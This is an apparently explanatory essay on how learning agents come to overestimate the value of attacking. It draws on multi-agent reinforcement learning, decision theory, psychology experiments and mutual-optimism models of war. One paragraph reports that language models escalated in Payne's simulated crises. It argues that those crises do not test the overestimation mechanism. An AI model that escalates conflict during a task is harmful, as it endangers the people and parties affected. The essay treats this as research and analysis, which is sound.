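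Li and colleagues found substantial overestimation when they trained teams to fight in the video game StarCraft. QMIX, the standard method they tested, accumulated a large positive error compared with the rewards the team later collected. Their own method replaces the highest value in the target with a weighted average over joint actions in which at most one agent departs from the best-looking choice, giving more weight to those similar to that choice. This reduced the error and, on one very hard map, raised the median win rate from 38% to 76%.

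These experiments show that overestimation occurs among agents that learn together and that reducing it can improve play. But both report only an overall error, as the Atari experiments did, so neither shows whether the agents overrated attacks more than other actions. Attacks are also an ordinary part of the task in the StarCraft battles. In addition, the network that supplied the similarity weights grouped a unit's attacks together, apart from its movements. If the action with the highest estimated value is an attack, the average therefore gives more weight to other attacks, and an error that inflated all attacks by a similar amount could largely remain.

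Ackermann and colleagues' method could answer the question. A researcher would save situations from training, make the agent attack in some copies and hold back in others, play each copy out many times, and compare the results with the agent's value estimates for the two actions. The researcher would also have to freeze the opponents as they were when the estimates were made. Otherwise, an estimate that was wrong from the start would look the same as one that had gone out of date.

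The simulated crises between language models that Payne published in February 2026 show escalation, but they don't test this mechanism. They record no learned action values, so there is no estimated value of attacking to compare with the actual value. A model might escalate because of its training text, its instructions or the game's incentives, without having overestimated the value of attacking from a small sample of attacks.

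## Why agents that choose to attack tend to have been too optimistic

Agents are more likely to attack when they overestimate the value of attacking, so agents that overestimate it are overrepresented among those that attack. In the trade-or-attack example, the agents that attacked had overrated attack by 2.3 on average, although the average estimate across all agents was correct.

Attackers were also too optimistic when the hot stove effect had made estimates too low overall. An agent that knows trade is worth about 1 attacks only if it rates attack above that. Since attack is worth 0, every agent that prefers it has overrated it by roughly 1 or more.

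Agents that attack tend to overestimate the value of attacking even when it is the right choice. If attack were worth 2, 69% of agents would rightly choose it, and they would still overestimate its value by about 1.0 on average. A lower return than the agent expected is therefore poor evidence that it should have stayed at peace.

The pattern weakens when agents attack for reasons unrelated to their estimates. If an agent moves at random 10% of the time, 5% of its decisions are random attacks, and its estimates of attack's value have an average error of zero in those cases. Including these attacks lowers the average overestimate among attackers from 2.3 to 1.9. When attack is worse than trade by 4 instead of 1, about 70% of attacks are random, and including them lowers the average from 4.7 to 1.4.

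The pattern also disappears, averaged over all the situations the prior describes, if agents shrink their estimates using a correct prior.

### Whether people allow for the error

That last exception requires a correct prior. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) considers rational agents whose priors differ. When such an agent picks the action it thinks most likely to succeed, it overestimates that action's chances more often than it underestimates them.

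Suppose a general can attack by either of two routes. The general's estimate of each route's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is an outside observer's, independently of the general's. The general picks the route with the higher estimate and on average gives it a 67% chance, while the observer gives it 50%. With ten routes, the general's average rises to 91% and the observer's stays at 50%. This gap can arise even if both reason perfectly from their own starting points.

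Van den Steen derives further biases from this mechanism. Agents blame failure on outside factors but credit success to their own choice of action, and they overestimate both their control over the outcome and the precision of their estimates. Van den Steen (2002) adds in *Skill or Luck?* that such biases hinder learning. A general who was 91% sure of victory will naturally blame a defeat on bad luck. An ordinary Q-learning agent shares the optimism but doesn't explain away failure, because its update moves the estimate by the same fraction of the error whatever caused the defeat.

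People could in principle correct for the error by expecting less from whatever they choose. But in four studies of students and managers in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018), participants behaved as if unaware of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, they estimated house prices, job candidates' scores or the money in jars. Their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged an option by itself, but they overestimated the top option in a set.

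Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes a house-price experiment in which participants looked at listings of recently sold homes, picked the one they thought had sold for the most and estimated its price. They overestimated that price significantly, compared with estimates for single houses that the researchers had assigned at random. In a later experiment, people overestimated the houses they went on to choose even before choosing them, so a wish to justify a decision already made can't explain that result.

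The overestimation was larger when the options had similar true values, when their values were more uncertain and when there were more options. All three findings match the mathematics of the optimizer's curse.

A follow-up, *From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022), traces the problem to people whose interpretations of noisy information add noise of their own, and who then use those interpretations directly as forecasts. An agent that treats the average of nine raids as the value of raiding does much the same. None of these experiments involved a conflict, so they support the general mechanism but not any claim specific to attacks.

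Human optimism before an attack can also come from the process of deciding. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs information about a possible business venture one item at a time. After the introduction, each item was written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. People tend to read such items as supporting the option they already favour, and their growing confidence makes them distort the next item more. Boyle and colleagues report that this cycle built unjustified confidence in the chosen action, whether people accepted or rejected the venture.

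A leader leaning towards peace would therefore become too sure of peace. A Q-learner that updates by a fixed formula doesn't share this bias, because the bias changes how people read evidence. Overconfident human attackers are only weak evidence for the statistical mechanism, since the bias may also have contributed to their overconfidence.

### Five agents and one neighbour

The error matters more when several agents can each start a conflict. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* models a group in which each member goes ahead with an initiative if its own estimate of the value is positive. These members all want the common good, but the arithmetic also applies to agents that pursue their own gain.

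Suppose five agents trade with the same neighbour, and each has its own record of 100 trades and nine raids. Each wrongly prefers attack with probability 0.31. If their errors are independent, all five prefer trade with probability 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, so at least one prefers attack with probability 0.84. When at least one does, the most optimistic agent overrates attack by about 2.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a lone attacker.

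The rule for starting an attack matters as much as the number of agents. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could raid, the chance of a raid would be about 18%, lower than if one agent decided alone.

Agents that learned from the same data are likely to share some errors. The next table shows how the results change when the five agents' errors are correlated and everything else stays the same.

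| Correlation between agents' errors | At least one prefers attack | All five prefer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 19% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone attacks, but they don't make any single agent more accurate. The expected number of agents that prefer attack is about 1.5 in every row, but when errors are shared, the mistakes coincide. Five copies of one frozen network in the same situation would all raid or all trade, which is worse for a neighbour that could survive one raid but not five. A shared training set alone doesn't determine how correlated the errors are, because agents may still differ in their starting weights and in what they learn later.

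### What an opponent's willingness to fight reveals

One side can launch a raid on its own, but some wars happen only if both sides are willing to fight. A well-known explanation of war, associated with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, is that both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) object that a rational agent should learn something from its opponent's willingness to fight.

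They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small cost, say 0.1. If either declines, both get nothing. A naive player who treats the other die as equally likely to show any number plays with a 4, 5 or 6 and expects to win 0.5 on average before the cost. But when two naive players both agree to play, their winnings average zero, since one's gain is the other's loss.

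A rational Alice knows that even a naive Bob plays only with a 4 or more, so with a 4 she can at best tie and should decline. Bob can reason the same way, so both play only with a 5 or 6. But then a 5 can at best tie, so they should play only with a 6. Two 6s always tie, and both players would pay the cost for nothing, so nobody plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that two countries that start from the same prior will not go to war if either can obtain a settlement instead. War would then require both countries to prefer it, and a country prefers war only if it expects its chance of winning to exceed its share of the settlement by at least its cost of fighting. Averaged over all the situations in which war breaks out, the two countries' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares. If both preferred war, 1 would therefore have to be at least 1 plus the costs of fighting,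 which is impossible.

A learner that tracks only its own action values doesn't make this inference, but it can sometimes reach the same conclusion from its rewards. Suppose a Q-learner plays the dice game many times against a naive Bob and keeps a separate estimate for each number it might roll. Agreeing to play with a 4 earns it about −0.38 on average, because Bob declines whenever he has a low number. Its estimate for 4 falls below zero, and it stops playing 4s without modeling why Bob agrees.

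Learning this way takes a lot of experience. Agreeing to play with a 5 is worth −0.05, and the learner needs more than 130 trials to get its standard error that small. Few agents fight that many similar wars. What the learner concludes also depends on its past opponents. If it trained against someone who accepted every contest, it would correctly value playing a 4 at about +0.07, but would then use the same value against Bob, who is more selective.

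The learner could do better if its description of the situation included whether the opponent was standing firm. It could then estimate the value of fighting a willing opponent separately, though from even fewer trials. Without this information, it resembles the non-rational actor described by Slantchev and Tarar (2011) in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, who infers nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight.

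Fey and Ramsay extend their proof to some imperfect reasoners, including ones who ignore bad news. But they acknowledge that war through mutual optimism may be possible if the two sides have different priors, as Van den Steen's agents do. There is also no reason to expect the common-prior assumption to hold for two learners that have different starting estimates or training histories and act on their raw averages.

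Slantchev and Tarar reject the proof on other grounds, arguing that it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war. In their model, one country offers a division of a disputed good, and the other accepts or fights. Suppose the second country would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The first country can guarantee peace by offering 0.7 of the good, or it can offer 0.3, which only a weak opponent accepts. The low offer has a higher expected payoff unless the probability that the opponent is strong exceeds two-thirds. War can therefore result from a rational risk, without systematic overestimation by either side.

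In the trade-or-attack example, the agent can raid its neighbour without the neighbour's agreement. For such cases, Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war, and that the possibility of optimism on one side is enough to create some risk of it. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that war requires both sides to be overconfident, but it gives little reason to expect an agent that underestimates its neighbour to hold back. Inference can even encourage an attack, because a neighbour that could have struck first and didn't may be weak.

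### When overestimation pays

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated competing states and found that those that overestimated how well their attacks would go outcompeted more accurate ones, even though such errors should harm the states that make them.

The simulations usually started with 50 states on a 30×30 grid of provinces. Each state judged its own strength by multiplying its resources by a fixed confidence factor, α, so a state with an α of 2 believed it was twice as strong as it was. It saw its rivals' resources accurately. At the start, the typical state had an α of 1, meaning no bias. At each step, every state attacked the neighbour it thought it had the best chance of beating, if it put that chance above 50%. True resources determined the odds of victory, and the winner took a province from the loser.

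Overconfident states came to dominate. Across a wide range of settings, the median α at the end was always above 1, between 1.05 and 3.09, although states with extremely high values did badly. Johnson and colleagues give three reasons:

- Overconfident states fought more wars. Many were destroyed, but a few won several in a row, and their extra provinces made later victories easier.
- They more often joined attacks on a weak state that others were already attacking, which forced the victim to divide its defences.
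- When states attacked only with a large advantage, accurate ones passed up many wars they would probably have won.

Johnson and colleagues found that overconfidence lost its advantage as fighting consumed more resources, and that underconfident states did better when states were willing to attack at less than even odds. They do not claim that overconfidence is still an advantage in modern wars.

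The simulation by Johnson and colleagues shows how overestimation could persist, but not that learning from noisy rewards would produce it. The states never revised α after a defeat, and new states inherited it from old ones, so overconfidence spread through conquest. They argue that learning would only speed this up, because states would copy successful neighbours. A state that learned from its own lost wars might instead become more cautious.

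The states also had no action values. They compared their chance of winning the next war with a fixed threshold, which ignores how an early conquest helps in later wars. Overestimating their own strength partly made up for this. An agent with accurate action values would already count the later gains, so it could make the profitable attacks without overestimating its strength.
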